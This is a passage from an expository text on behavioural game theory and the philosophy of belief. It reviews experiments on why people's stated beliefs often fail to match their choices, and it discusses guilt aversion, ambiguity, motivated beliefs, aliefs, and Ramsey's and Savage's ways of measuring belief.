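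A high rate of best response doesn't prove that people used their beliefs to choose. In a constant-sum game, the equilibrium action also maximizes a player's guaranteed payoff, so she can find it without predicting what her opponent will do. About 80 percent of the choices in Rey-Biel's experiment were equilibrium actions. Someone who chose the equilibrium action because it was safe, and only later considered what the other player would do, could easily have stated a belief that happened to justify the choice.

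### Noise in beliefs as well as in choices

The simplest explanation for mismatches between stated beliefs and actions is that people make random errors. In models with a noisy best response, such as the logit rule, the player has one fixed belief and only the choice is random. To test whether beliefs also vary, Friedman and Ward asked students at Columbia University and Barnard College for their beliefs about the same games several times.

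The games had this form, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

A payoff of 20 was a 20 percent chance of winning $10. Friedman and Ward used six values of X, from 1 to 80. In the first stage of the main treatment, 110 students played without stating beliefs. They then played each of the six games five more times, mixed in with other games. Each time, they stated a belief about what the students in the other role had done in the first stage, and chose an action. They got no feedback until the end, so they had no new information that should have changed their minds.

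The students still changed their stated beliefs about the same game. The gap between a student's highest and lowest stated probability averaged 25 points for row players and 21 for column players. Average beliefs stayed stable throughout the session, and removing each student's trend reduced the gaps only slightly. The variation predicted what the students did, so it was not just careless reporting. Even among column players whose stated beliefs were at least 30 points from the level at which they should switch actions, a one-point change in stated belief went with a change of about half a point in the probability of choosing a given action.

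Friedman and Ward use two maps to separate noise in actions from noise in beliefs. The action map takes a player's belief and gives the probability that she will choose each action. The belief map takes the opponent's actual behaviour and gives a distribution of beliefs the player might hold about it. Standard best response removes the noise from the action map, while quantal response equilibrium removes it from the belief map.

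They then predicted how often each student would choose each action, allowing only one kind of noise at a time. To remove the noise in beliefs, they assumed that each student held her median stated belief in each game and chose with errors. To remove the noise in choices, they used all five of her stated beliefs and assumed that she best responded to each one. For row players, both methods missed the true frequency by 11 percentage points on average. For column players, the average miss was 13 points with noisy choices and 16 with noisy beliefs. Four students who almost always chose the worse action caused most of that difference. Predicting that everyone chose at random would have missed by 36 points for row players and 41 for column players.

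Noise in beliefs and noise in choices lead to different predictions about other decisions. Suppose Ann hunts the stag 60 percent of the time when a hare is worth 3. If she chooses carelessly, she should also make many mistakes when choosing between a sure 3.2 and a sure 3. If her choices vary because her opinion of Bob varies, she should take the 3.2 nearly every time, since neither payoff depends on Bob. Friedman and Ward use a similar example to show that a model with noise only in the choices can fit one game perfectly and then predict far too many errors in another.

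Some of the mismatches in their experiment probably came from difficult arithmetic. Column players best responded 85 percent of the time and row players only 64 percent. A column player has to decide only whether the probability of Up is above or below 50 percent. A row player in the game with X = 1 should choose Up only if she is more than 95 percent sure of Left. If she is 90 percent sure, Down is much better, but this is easy to miss.

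Noisy beliefs can explain why Ann hunts the stag on some days and the hare on others. They can explain a mismatch between her stated belief and her choice only if her belief changes between stating it and acting on it. If she used the same belief for both and always best responded to it, her choices would fit her statements every time, no matter how much the belief varied from day to day.

### People who are unsure what they believe

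Ann may know that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and also say that her football team has a 50 percent chance of winning. She will give the same answer if asked about the coin again, but she may keep changing her mind about the match as she thinks about the home crowd and then about the injured striker. Wolff and Folli, whose paper first circulated in 2018 under the names Wolff and Bauer, think this kind of uncertainty explains many mismatches between stated beliefs and actions.

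In their model, Ann has a range of possible beliefs about Bob, with some more likely to come to mind than others. Each time she needs a belief, she draws one from this range and treats it as correct. She draws once when she chooses and again when she reports. Suppose 80 percent of her draws are above 0.75 and 20 percent are below. She then hunts the stag 80 percent of the time, and states a belief that justifies hunting it 80 percent of the time. Her choice fits her statement if both draws fall on the same side of 0.75, which happens with probability

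0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

So if Ann departs from her usual opinion in only one task in five, her choices and statements will appear inconsistent almost a third of the time. Half of these mismatches come from an unusual choice and half from an unusual statement.

Wolff and Folli tested whether people act on their stated beliefs with 55 participants at the University of Konstanz. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw between 0 and 360 choices that people in an earlier experiment had made from a set of four labelled boxes. They then chose a box from the same set, and won €7 if it differed from the one chosen by a random person in that experiment. Afterwards, they stated the probability that this person had chosen each box. When their stated probabilities implied a single best choice, participants had made that choice 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had chosen at random.

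The researchers expected people to become more consistent as they saw more data, but the amount of data made no difference overall. In the model they built after seeing this result, the explanation is that data makes people more certain when it agrees with what they already thought and less certain when it contradicts it. The results fitted this. When a participant's stated belief pointed to the same box as the data, consistency rose from about 74 to 81 percent as the amount of data went from lowest to highest. When they pointed to different boxes, it fell from about 62 to 47 percent.

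Wolff and Folli had built their model to explain a surprising result, so they tested a new prediction of it in another experiment with 58 people. They asked participants for a belief, waited seven seconds, and asked for it again. Thirty of them changed their minds about the least likely box in at least three of the six rounds. People whose choices had fitted their first statement were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again, as the model predicts. Wolff and Folli told participants that they wanted to know whether estimates change over time, which might have encouraged some of the changes, but it is hard to see why this would mainly affect people whose choices had not fitted their first statement.

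In a third experiment, participants rated how certain they were of their stated beliefs. A participant who was one standard deviation more certain than usual was only about 4 percentage points more likely to best respond. That is a small effect when roughly a third of choices are inconsistent, although people may not be good at rating their own certainty. Wolff and Folli also excluded 30 of the 110 participants under a rule set in advance. In at least half of the rounds, these participants had chosen the box they thought the other person was most likely to have chosen, which gave them the lowest chance of winning. They may have misunderstood the game, and uncertainty about what others would do can't easily explain such a regular mistake.

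### Payoffs the experimenter did not measure

A choice may look inconsistent with a belief only because the experimenter is wrong about how much the subject values each outcome. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) therefore measured these values as well as subjects' beliefs. He had subjects choose between an outcome, such as $10 for each player, and a lottery that gave either a very good outcome or a very bad one. A subject's value for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the chance of the very good outcome at which she found the lottery equally attractive.

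These values made a large difference in the centipede game. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of some money, which ends the game, or passes, which lets the total grow. Two selfish players who reason backwards from the last turn should conclude that the first player will take immediately. In one of Healy's versions, passing risked only $1 and could give the other player several dollars more. In 44 percent of the situations he examined in this version, the player's reported values made passing the best choice whatever the other player did next. Players with such values passed 90 percent of the time when their turn came. An observer who knew only the money payoffs would have thought that these players had failed to reason backwards or held strange beliefs about their opponents.

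In Healy's prisoner's dilemma experiment, subjects' reported values and beliefs explained only about half of the cooperation. Two players who both cooperated got $10 each, and two who both defected got $5 each. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the other player got $1. Of the 144 subjects Healy could classify, 45 cooperated, though each would have earned more by defecting. Their reported values and beliefs justified cooperation for 24 of them. For 18 of the other 21, defecting was better by their own reported values, whatever the opponent did.

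Measuring values also revealed new mismatches, as 13 subjects defected although their reported values and beliefs favoured cooperation. Overall, 76 percent of the 144 subjects made the choice that fitted what they had reported. If subjects were assumed to care only about their own money, the 69 percent who defected would have counted as consistent.

Healy concludes that the 18 cooperators probably valued the act of cooperating, not just its results. His method can't measure this. To pay people honestly for stating how much they value cooperating, he would sometimes have to make them cooperate, and opponents who knew this would change their beliefs. Noise in the reported values could also have produced some of the mismatches.

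Healy found other patterns in games where nearly everyone reported selfish values. In one, each player preferred a different equilibrium, and many subjects chose the action for their own favourite even though they said they were almost certain that the opponent would play for the other one. When he let one player move first, the second player nearly always went along with that choice. People who acted inconsistently in one game were no more likely to do so in another, so a general tendency to choose badly doesn't seem to be the cause.

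### When asking for a belief changes the choice

Asking Ann what Bob will do could change her own choice, because she may not have thought about his incentives until the experimenter asked. Friedman and Ward found that row players chose differently once they had to state beliefs, while column players did not change significantly. To check whether practice caused the change, they had another 54 students play both stages without stating any beliefs, and these students' choices did not change. Friedman and Ward think the question made row players reason further, moving some from level 1 to level 3.

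Rutström and Wilcox found something similar in an earlier experiment, where subjects repeatedly played a game much like the one with X = 1. Asking for beliefs changed the behaviour only of the player with unequal payoffs. In other experiments, the effect was smaller or absent. Healy found it in one of his eight games, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. In Rey-Biel's experiment, it made no significant difference whether people stated beliefs before each choice or after all ten games. However, he notes that his first set of tests, which compared groups of only ten people, could miss quite large differences.

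The timing of the question determines whether this effect should increase or reduce mismatches. If Ann states a belief just before she chooses, the question may prompt her to use a belief she would otherwise have ignored, which would make her look more consistent in the experiment than she is in ordinary life. This might be why the best-response rate in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment was 59 percent when people stated beliefs first, compared with 52 percent overall. If she has already chosen, the question may lead her to think about Bob for the first time, and she may state a more sophisticated belief than the one she acted on. That would explain why Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found deeper thinking in people's stated beliefs than in their actions.

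### Investors' beliefs and their portfolios

Outside the laboratory, people can have much more at stake and more time to think. Giglio, Maggiori, Stroebel and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, asked clients of the investment company Vanguard what returns they expected from shares, and compared their answers with what they owned. More optimistic investors held more shares, but the difference was small. An investor who expected a return one percentage point higher over the next year had about 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares.

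A textbook formula suggests a much stronger response. It sets the share of an investor's portfolio in stocks equal to the return she expects above the safe rate, divided by the product of the variance of returns and a number for her dislike of risk. If the standard deviation of returns is 20 percent and that number is 4, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise that share by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points.

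Many investors rarely change their portfolios, so some of the gap reflects inattention and delay. The response was stronger among people who traded often, checked their accounts more, or felt more confident in their beliefs. A change in belief did not predict when people would trade, but it did predict whether they would buy or sell when they did. So someone's portfolio may be poor evidence of her current beliefs but still partly reflect what she believed when she last changed it.

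The same researchers followed these investors through the stock market crash of early 2020. The people who had been most optimistic in February lowered their expectations the most and sold the most shares. The most pessimistic left their portfolios largely unchanged.

### Which is the real belief?

When Ann says 60 percent and hunts the stag, her action shows at most that her belief was between 75 and 100 percent, and it shows even that only if we know her values and she best responded. The mismatch itself gives us a reason to doubt those assumptions. We also have reason to doubt what she said, because more money usually depends on her choice than on her answer, and it is easy to say things one doesn't mean.

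Sometimes no belief could explain the action. Healy's 18 cooperators preferred the results of defecting whatever their opponents did. If their reported values were right, no belief about their opponents would make cooperating consistent with those values, so we can't conclude that they misreported what they expected. The mismatch came from something else, such as a wish to do the decent thing.

Checking whether people's stated beliefs are accurate doesn't answer the question either, because people can sincerely believe things that are false. In Wolff and Folli's experiment, participants gave the other person's actual choice an average probability of only 25.4 percent, barely above the 25 percent they would have given it by treating the four boxes as equally likely. Even so, most of their own choices fitted what they had said they expected.

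A better test is whether the stated belief helps predict the person's other choices. Friedman and Ward's students generally passed this test. Column players usually chose the action that their stated belief favoured, and they did so more often as the belief became stronger. Schotter and Trevino similarly conclude in their survey that people generally base their behaviour on the beliefs they state. Stated beliefs can help predict choices even if many individual choices don't match them.

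Ann may also have more than one belief. If she draws a new belief each time she needs one, her statement and her choice each reflect an opinion she really held at that moment. Or, as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest, she may see the game differently when she plays it than when she predicts her opponent's move.

An experimenter can distinguish some of these cases by asking Ann about Bob many times and varying the value of the hare to find where she switches. If her statements range from 0.6 to 0.9 but centre on 0.8, and she switches at a hare worth about 3.2, her beliefs and choices agree apart from noise. If her statements centre on 0.6 and she still switches at 3.2, random variation can't explain the difference. He then has to find out whether the question changed her mind, whether she values something he hasn't measured, or whether she uses one belief to answer him and another to hunt.

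## What do human beliefs contain that a predicted action leaves out?

Suppose Bob lends Ann his car for the weekend. He will thank her politely whether or not she returns it with a full tank, so predicting what he will do doesn't help her decide whether to fill it. But she may still stop for petrol if she thinks he expects a full tank. Her belief about his expectations can change what she does, and a prediction of his action leaves that belief out.

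### Beliefs that change the payoffs

In an ordinary game, a player's payoff depends only on what happens. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs can also depend on what the players believe. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) surveys the models economists have since built this way, including models of guilt, disappointment, anger and concern for reputation.

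Suppose that Bob has trusted Ann with some money. If she shares it, she gets 10 and he gets 12. If she keeps it, she gets 14 and he gets nothing. Bob thought she would share with probability t, so on average he expected 12t. If Ann lets him down, her guilt costs her half of the amount he expected and did not get. Her payoffs are then:

- Share: 10
- Keep: 14 − 0.5 × 12t = 14 − 6t

Sharing is a best response once t reaches 2/3. Keeping the money is worth 11 to her if Bob put a probability of 0.5 on her sharing, but only 8.6 if he put it at 0.9.

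Ann doesn't know t, so she relies on her second-order belief. If she thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, her average estimate of t is 0.7. Keeping is then worth 9.8 to her, so she shares. In the recursive models, a player's opinion about her opponent's beliefs mattered because it helped her predict his next move, but Bob has no next move here. With the money payoffs alone, Ann would keep everything regardless of what she thought Bob believed, and so would a level-k player at any level above 0.

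Ann can also learn something about t from Bob's decision to trust her. Suppose he could have taken a sure 5 instead. If he cares only about his own money and best responds, he must have expected at least 5 from trusting her. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show in a similar game how such an inference can change what a player wants to do. If guilt lowers Ann's payoff by more than 0.8 of the shortfall, keeping the money is worth less than 14 − 0.8 × 5 = 10 to her, so what she has inferred about Bob's belief leads her to share.

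### Do people share because others expect them to?

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested for guilt with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first player could take $5 for each of them or trust the second player. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or share, which gave the second player $10 and the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who trusted, and who thought the second would share with probability t, therefore expected $10t. A second player with Ann's sensitivity to guilt would share only if t was at least 0.8.

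The second players chose whether to share the money or keep it, then guessed what chance of sharing the first players who trusted them had expected. In all five versions of the experiment, those who shared guessed a higher chance than those who kept the money, as the guilt model predicts.

Letting the second player send a written message beforehand raised the rate of sharing from 44 to 67 percent. The rate rose similarly in a second pair of versions, where the sure payment was $7. Across the two versions with messages, 79 percent of the students who promised to share did share, compared with 33 percent of those who made no such promise. On the guilt account, a promise raises the first player's expectations, which makes breaking it more painful for the second player.

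However, students who had promised guessed only about 8 points higher than those who had not. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression on two versions of their study, an 8-point gap goes with a difference of at most about 9 percentage points in the chance of sharing. The actual difference was 46 points, so most of it probably came from something other than the guesses. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether students kept their promises in order to impress the experimenters. It repeated the study so that the experimenters could not link choices to people, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

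In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) sometimes gave people who had made a promise a new partner, and told only them about the switch. If guilt depends on the partner's expectations, the switch should make no difference, because the new partner doesn't know about it. If people dislike breaking their word, they should feel less bound by the promise after a switch. Vanberg concluded that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and that people value keeping a promise in itself. An ordinary game can include this preference, since it depends only on what the person said and did. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that later studies have supported both explanations.

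Another problem is that students who shared may have guessed higher because of their choice, instead of choosing because of their second-order beliefs. A student who has decided to share may assume that most people would, and that the first players know this. Psychologists call this tendency to think that others are like oneself the false consensus effect. Charness and Dufwenberg accepted that their design could not rule it out.

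Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, ruled it out by asking the first players what they expected and showing each answer to the second player before he or she chose. The first players did not know that anyone would see their answers, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In a version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game with 44 pairs of students, the relationship disappeared:

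| | Average belief, students who shared | Average belief, students who kept |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, no messages | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, messages from the second player | 73.2% | 45.1% |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, belief disclosed | 41.6% | 45.7% |

In the first two rows, the belief is the second player's guess about the first players' expectations. In the last row, it is what the first player actually expected. Ellingsen and colleagues also found correlations close to zero in another trust game (0.09) and in a game where one student divided money with another (−0.08).

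These results don't rule out that some people feel guilt. The experiment had only 44 pairs, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also point out that second players learned the experimenters had kept something from the first players, and may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding. Different motives may also have cancelled out. A second player who wants to repay kindness should share less when the first player expected a lot back, because the first player's trust was then less generous. If some people feel guilt and others repay kindness, the overall correlation could be zero even though everyone cares what the partner expected. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) concluded in the published version that guilt aversion is smaller than previously thought, which seems fair.

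Economists who prefer models in which payoffs don't depend on beliefs can explain much of this sharing by a dislike of inequality. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, doubled the amount the first player started with. Sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent, as expected if second players dislike ending up with less than their partners. But the second players' estimates of what their partners expected also fell, so guilt could account for some of the drop.

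Charness and Dufwenberg's results also count against one prediction of the guilt model. A first player who gives up a sure $7 should expect more than one who gives up $5, so second players should feel more obliged to share. But without messages, 25 percent shared in the $7 version and 44 percent in the $5 version. Ellingsen and colleagues cite an experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith that found the reverse, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

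### What belief-dependent payoffs add, and what they cost

Experiments on lying give better evidence that payoffs depend on beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe one by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, in which people privately rolled a die with results from 0 to 5, reported a number, and received that amount. About 17 percent would report each number if everyone were honest, and everyone would report 5 if they cared only about money. In fact, 35 percent reported 5 and 25 percent reported 4. Someone who lies but wants to seem honest has a reason to report 4.

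When Gneezy and colleagues let the observer see the roll as well as the report, more people told either the truth or the most profitable lie. Each report earned the same money as before, but a smaller lie no longer made anyone look honest. An ordinary game can't explain the change, because its payoffs don't depend on what an observer learns after the last move. The original theory of 1989 can't explain it either, because it let payoffs depend on players' initial beliefs but not on their later ones. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that players revise during the game.

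A theorist can sometimes turn a psychological game into an ordinary one by adding an imaginary move in which the observer reports his belief and earns a reward for accuracy. The other player's payoff then depends on that report. The calculation gives the same result as long as the other player thinks the observer reports rationally. Battigalli and Dufwenberg object that this misdescribes a situation in which the observer does nothing. The belief also remains in the model, since the report is just the belief expressed as an action.

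Letting payoffs depend on beliefs repairs the omission but makes the model harder to test. If Ann shares, an observer learns only that her sensitivity to guilt multiplied by t is at least 1/3. She may be very sensitive to guilt and think Bob expected little, or less sensitive and think he expected a lot. To test the model, experimenters have to measure or change t separately and say in advance whether they expect guilt or a wish to repay kindness, because t should have opposite effects under the two motives. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* acknowledges that the general theory gives little guidance on how to model particular motives.

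Some of these models also make no single prediction. Suppose Ann can take a sure 0.6 or toss a coin for 2 or nothing. Disappointment costs her twice the amount by which she falls short of what she expected when she made her plan:

| | Value of the sure 0.6 | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann planned to take the sure 0.6** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Ann planned to toss the coin** | −0.2 | 0 |

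Either plan is best once she has made it. If she planned to toss the coin, she expected 1 on average, and taking 0.6 would be a disappointment. An observer who knows her payoffs and the odds can't predict her choice without knowing what she expected to do.

### Beliefs too vague for one probability

So far, Ann has had a definite probability for what Bob will do, but she may not know him well enough for that. Economists call odds ambiguous when a person doesn't know them, and call a dislike of such odds ambiguity aversion. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, note that Daniel Ellsberg found patterns of choice that systematically violate some basic properties of probability. In his best-known example, people would rather bet on a colour from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red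 can explain this, because if they think red is less likely than 50 percent in the second urn, they should want to bet on black from that urn.

Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey (2000), in *Non-Additive Beliefs and Strategic Equilibria*, applied this idea to games. In a simple version of their approach, Ann has a best guess p and a degree of doubt d about that guess. She values an action at

(1 − d) × its expected payoff + d × its worst payoff

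Suppose that in the stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, her p is 0.9 and her d is 0.2. Hunting stag is worth 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.88 to her, and hunting hare is worth 3. She hunts hare even though her best guess is that Bob will hunt stag with probability 0.9. An observer who assumed she acted on a single probability would conclude from her choice that her p was at most 0.75.

Doubt can also remove an equilibrium. If d is above 0.25, Ann won't hunt stag even when her best guess is that Bob certainly will, because the stag is then worth less than 3 to her. In the version with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, she would still hunt it for d up to 0.5. The model predicts that people should stop cooperating at a lower level of doubt in the first game than in the second.

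In *Granny versus Game Theorist* (2008), Eichberger, Kelsey and Burkhard Schipper had subjects play several games against a grandmother, a game theorist or other subjects. If the subjects disliked ambiguity, their choices imply that they faced more of it against the grandmother than against the game theorist. They also chose safer actions in the games where, in theory, ambiguity should matter more.

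A level-k theorist could explain the difference between opponents without appealing to ambiguity. Subjects may have thought that the grandmother would choose roughly at random, which is an ordinary belief with a probability for each action. Ann's choice in the stag hunt can also be explained without ambiguity, because Stag has the same expected payoff of 2.88 for someone with no doubts and a p of 0.72.

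An experimenter can tell these two people apart with the same kind of known-odds lottery that he could use to find p. He compares the lottery first with a prize for Bob hunting stag, then with the same prize for Bob hunting hare, and each time finds the chance of winning that makes the person indifferent between the two. For a person with no doubts and a p of 0.72, those chances are 0.72 and 0.28, which add up to 1. For Ann, they are 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is her doubt.

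Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2019), in *Trust as a Decision under Ambiguity*, similarly used known odds to separate beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity in a trust game. People were less likely to trust if they disliked ambiguity more, and more likely to trust if they had a higher opinion of others. Both effects would have looked like differences in belief to an observer who saw only whether someone trusted. People who distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events were also less likely to act on their beliefs, which may explain some of the mismatches between stated beliefs and choices.

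The enlarged model repairs the omission by adding only one number, which an experimenter can measure. A fuller version adds a second number for how much of the doubt goes to the best payoff instead of the worst, to allow for people who like a long shot. But if the theorist can choose both numbers after seeing the choice, the model can fit any choice in the stag hunt. With enough doubt, Ann hunts hare if she thinks about the worst payoff and stag if she thinks about the best, whatever her p is. The theorist therefore has to measure doubt in one set of choices and use it to predict another.

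### Beliefs that follow from interests

In all these models, Ann forms a belief and then acts on it. Someone who needs beliefs only for making decisions would want them to be accurate, and would never turn down free information that might be useful. Molnar and Loewenstein argue that people also get pleasure and pain directly from their beliefs, and that economists recognised this long before they began to treat beliefs purely as a guide to decisions. They describe a model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers in a dangerous industry choose to believe that accidents are unlikely, which spares them fear but leads them to take fewer precautions.

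Economists use the term "motivated beliefs" for beliefs that people distort to suit their wishes. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) explain how someone could do this without being foolish. In their model, a person can make herself more likely to forget bad news, but she knows that she does this.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Ann hears something good about Bob, which would make it harder for her to take his money. When she does hear something, she forgets it 60 percent of the time. Later, she can't remember hearing anything. If she ignored her habit, she would be sure that there had been nothing to hear. If she allows for it, she works out the probability as follows:

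0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

Her habit therefore partly undermines itself. If she forgot everything good about Bob, she couldn't infer anything from having no memory, and she would be back at 50 percent.

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, looked for motivated beliefs in an experiment where one player could take tokens from another. The second player could accept a side payment, similar to a bribe, that reduced their combined total. The experimenters let some of the first players take a larger share of the tokens than others, without telling the second players. First players who could take more did so, were more likely to think that their partner would accept the side payment, and guessed that a larger proportion of the second players would act unfairly. The second players had no reason to behave differently in the two groups, so the difference in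 beliefs apparently came from what the first players stood to gain.

A small calculation shows why the size of the gain could matter. Suppose each token Ann takes is worth 1 to her, minus guilt equal to 1.5 times the probability that Bob is honest. If she thinks that probability is 0.6, she gains 0.1 per token. If she can persuade herself that it is only 0.2, she gains 0.7 per token, but persuading herself takes an effort that costs her 3:

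| | Keeps her honest opinion of Bob | Persuades herself he is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann can take 2 tokens** | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| **Ann can take 8 tokens** | 0.8 | 2.6 |

She thinks badly of Bob only when enough money depends on it.

The false consensus effect offers a simpler explanation. A player who has just taken many tokens has learned that at least one ordinary person behaves greedily when she can, so she may reasonably raise her estimate of how many others do. Her belief then follows from her action without necessarily serving as an excuse for it. An experimenter could test this by asking her about strangers as well as her partner. She should think worse of people in general if she is learning from her own behaviour, but mainly of her partner if she is looking for an excuse.

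The enlarged model can describe a belief that changes when the evidence hasn't, which a predicted action can't. But a theorist who picks the motive after hearing the belief can explain almost any error, for example by saying that optimistic workers want to feel safe and pessimistic ones want to avoid disappointment. Di Tella and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the temptation themselves and predicting which way beliefs would change. The model also needs some limit on how far people can deceive themselves, and neither the choice nor the stated belief shows that limit.

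Motivated belief is another reason an action can fit a stated belief without resulting from it. Ann might have taken the tokens whatever she thought of Bob, and decided afterwards that he was a cheat.

### Beliefs held in some situations and not in others

In *In-Between Believing*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2001) discusses someone who is gradually forgetting a former roommate's surname. For some years he can recognise it in a list but can't produce it when asked. Eventually he can't do either. It seems wrong to look for the day he stopped believing that this was the roommate's name. Schwitzgebel concludes that for much of the time, it is not quite right to say either that he believes it or that he doesn't.

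In later work, Schwitzgebel describes a woman called Juliet, who sincerely argues that people of all races are equally intelligent and would defend this view against anyone. But when a black student makes a clever remark in class, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, and she is slower to notice black students' ability. Her reactions vary with the situation, but her confidence is not middling, since she is sure of her view when she discusses it.

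A single probability can't describe a belief that changes with the situation, even as an average. Suppose that over dinner, Ann would say there is a 90 percent chance that Bob will hunt the stag, and would bet accordingly. In the forest, with a hare running past, she acts as if the chance were 50 percent. The average, 70 percent, is below the 75 percent threshold for hunting the stag, so it wrongly predicts that over dinner she would refuse to commit to the hunt. The situation determines which belief she uses, whereas random fluctuations would make her change her mind in both places.

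In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Szabó Gendler explains some of these cases differently. Tourists would not step onto the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon unless they believed it would hold them, but many tremble once they are on it. Gendler says they fully believe the walkway is safe but also have a conflicting "alief", an automatic reaction that combines an impression of danger, a feeling of fear and an urge to get off. On Schwitzgebel's view, a strong enough reaction would count against saying they fully believe it is safe. The disagreement depends partly on whether believing something consists in being disposed to act and react in certain ways.

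One of Gendler's examples is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. People watched sugar go into two bottles, then chose which one to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were less willing to drink from the bottle with the cyanide label, even though they had put it there themselves.

A defender of the simpler model could argue that these people believed the sugar was safe and just disliked the label. This is a claim about payoffs, and we can test it by offering money. Someone who would drink from the bottle for an extra dollar doesn't seriously think it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her, because that would mean she values her life at less than $1,000. If she would also happily bet that the bottle contains only sugar, her dislike of the label explains her reluctance well enough.

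That reply works less well for Juliet, because disliking some outcome doesn't explain why she gets the facts wrong. Her surprise at the student's remark depends on what she expected, and she would keep misjudging things even if someone paid her to be accurate and she tried her best.

A theorist could repair the model by giving Ann a separate p for each situation, such as 0.9 at dinner and 0.5 in the forest. Without further restrictions, the model could then fit any inconsistency, so it would predict nothing. The theorist needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which situations share the same p. If the rule is that Ann's p is 0.9 when she has time to think and 0.5 when she must decide quickly, the model predicts that she will switch from Stag to Hare when a hare is worth 3.6 kilos if she has time, and 2 kilos if she doesn't. These switching points should be the same at dinner and in the forest.

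An alief is harder to add in this way because it is not an estimate of how likely something is. The tourist's alief includes an urge to get off the walkway. A theorist who modeled it as a low probability of safety would wrongly predict that she would also bet on the glass breaking. Lowering the utility she gets from standing there avoids that mistake, but it leaves out the impression of danger that Gendler considers part of the alief.

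## Can an action itself count as a belief?

If Ann says that Bob will certainly hunt the stag, but she won't bet a dollar on it, her friends may decide that she doesn't believe it. Some philosophers and economists have gone further and defined a belief by the choices that go with it. Others describe an action as a kind of belief, namely a prediction that a person makes true by holding it.

### Belief as a readiness to bet

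In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a degree of belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. The simplest way to do this is with money. If Ann would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if Bob hunts the stag, her degree of belief is 0.7. Ramsey thought this was too crude, because people may enjoy or dislike betting, and because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. His own method works out both values and beliefs from choices:

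1. Find an event that Ann doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. She prefers a deer to a hare. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the deer on heads and the hare on tails or the reverse, her degree of belief in heads is 0.5.
2. Use the coin to measure her values. If she likes a rabbit exactly as much as a coin toss for a deer or nothing, the rabbit's value is halfway between the other two. Further comparisons fill in the scale.
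3. Find a sure outcome that she likes exactly as much as a gamble on Bob. Her degree of belief that she will win the gamble is (sure value − losing value) / (winning value − losing value).

If winning is worth 4 to her, losing is worth 0 and the matching sure outcome is worth 3.2, her degree of belief is 0.8.

Ramsey held that a belief is a disposition, not an act. He compared it to the poisonousness of arsenic, which is real even if nobody eats any. So even while she is asleep, Ann can believe that Bob will hunt the stag.

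In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and values together from a person's preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the person ranks all acts. Her ranking must meet certain consistency conditions. For example, if two acts have the same result when it rains, that result should not affect which she prefers. Savage proved that if she meets all the conditions, she ranks acts as if she had one set of probabilities and one scale of values and maximised her expected value. If she would rather win $10 on Bob hunting stag than on Bob hunting hare, she counts as thinking that he is more likely to hunt stag.

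The probabilities are unique only because Savage assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. This assumption ruled out Dora, the hunter whose rescaled beliefs and values led to the same choices as Ann's.

Both methods measure a belief by the choices that go with it, but the belief could still be a separate state that causes those choices. Savage's theorem doesn't require the further philosophical claim that Ann's belief consists in her readiness to bet.

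### Can choices define the payoffs of a game?

Economists who favour revealed preference define a preference by choice, so Ann prefers one thing to another if she chooses it when she could have either. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that this doesn't work in games. Ann would rather share a deer than have a hare, but with p = 0.5 she hunts hare. An economist who looked only at her choice would conclude that she prefers hares. To avoid this mistake, the economist has to know that she doubted Bob, which is a belief and not a preference.

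Ann can choose Stag or Hare, but she can't choose the outcome, because it also depends on Bob's choice. An economist could define the payoffs to fit her choice, but the payoffs would then already include the effect of her beliefs. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) quotes Hausman as saying that, in that case, "there would be nothing left for game theory to do".

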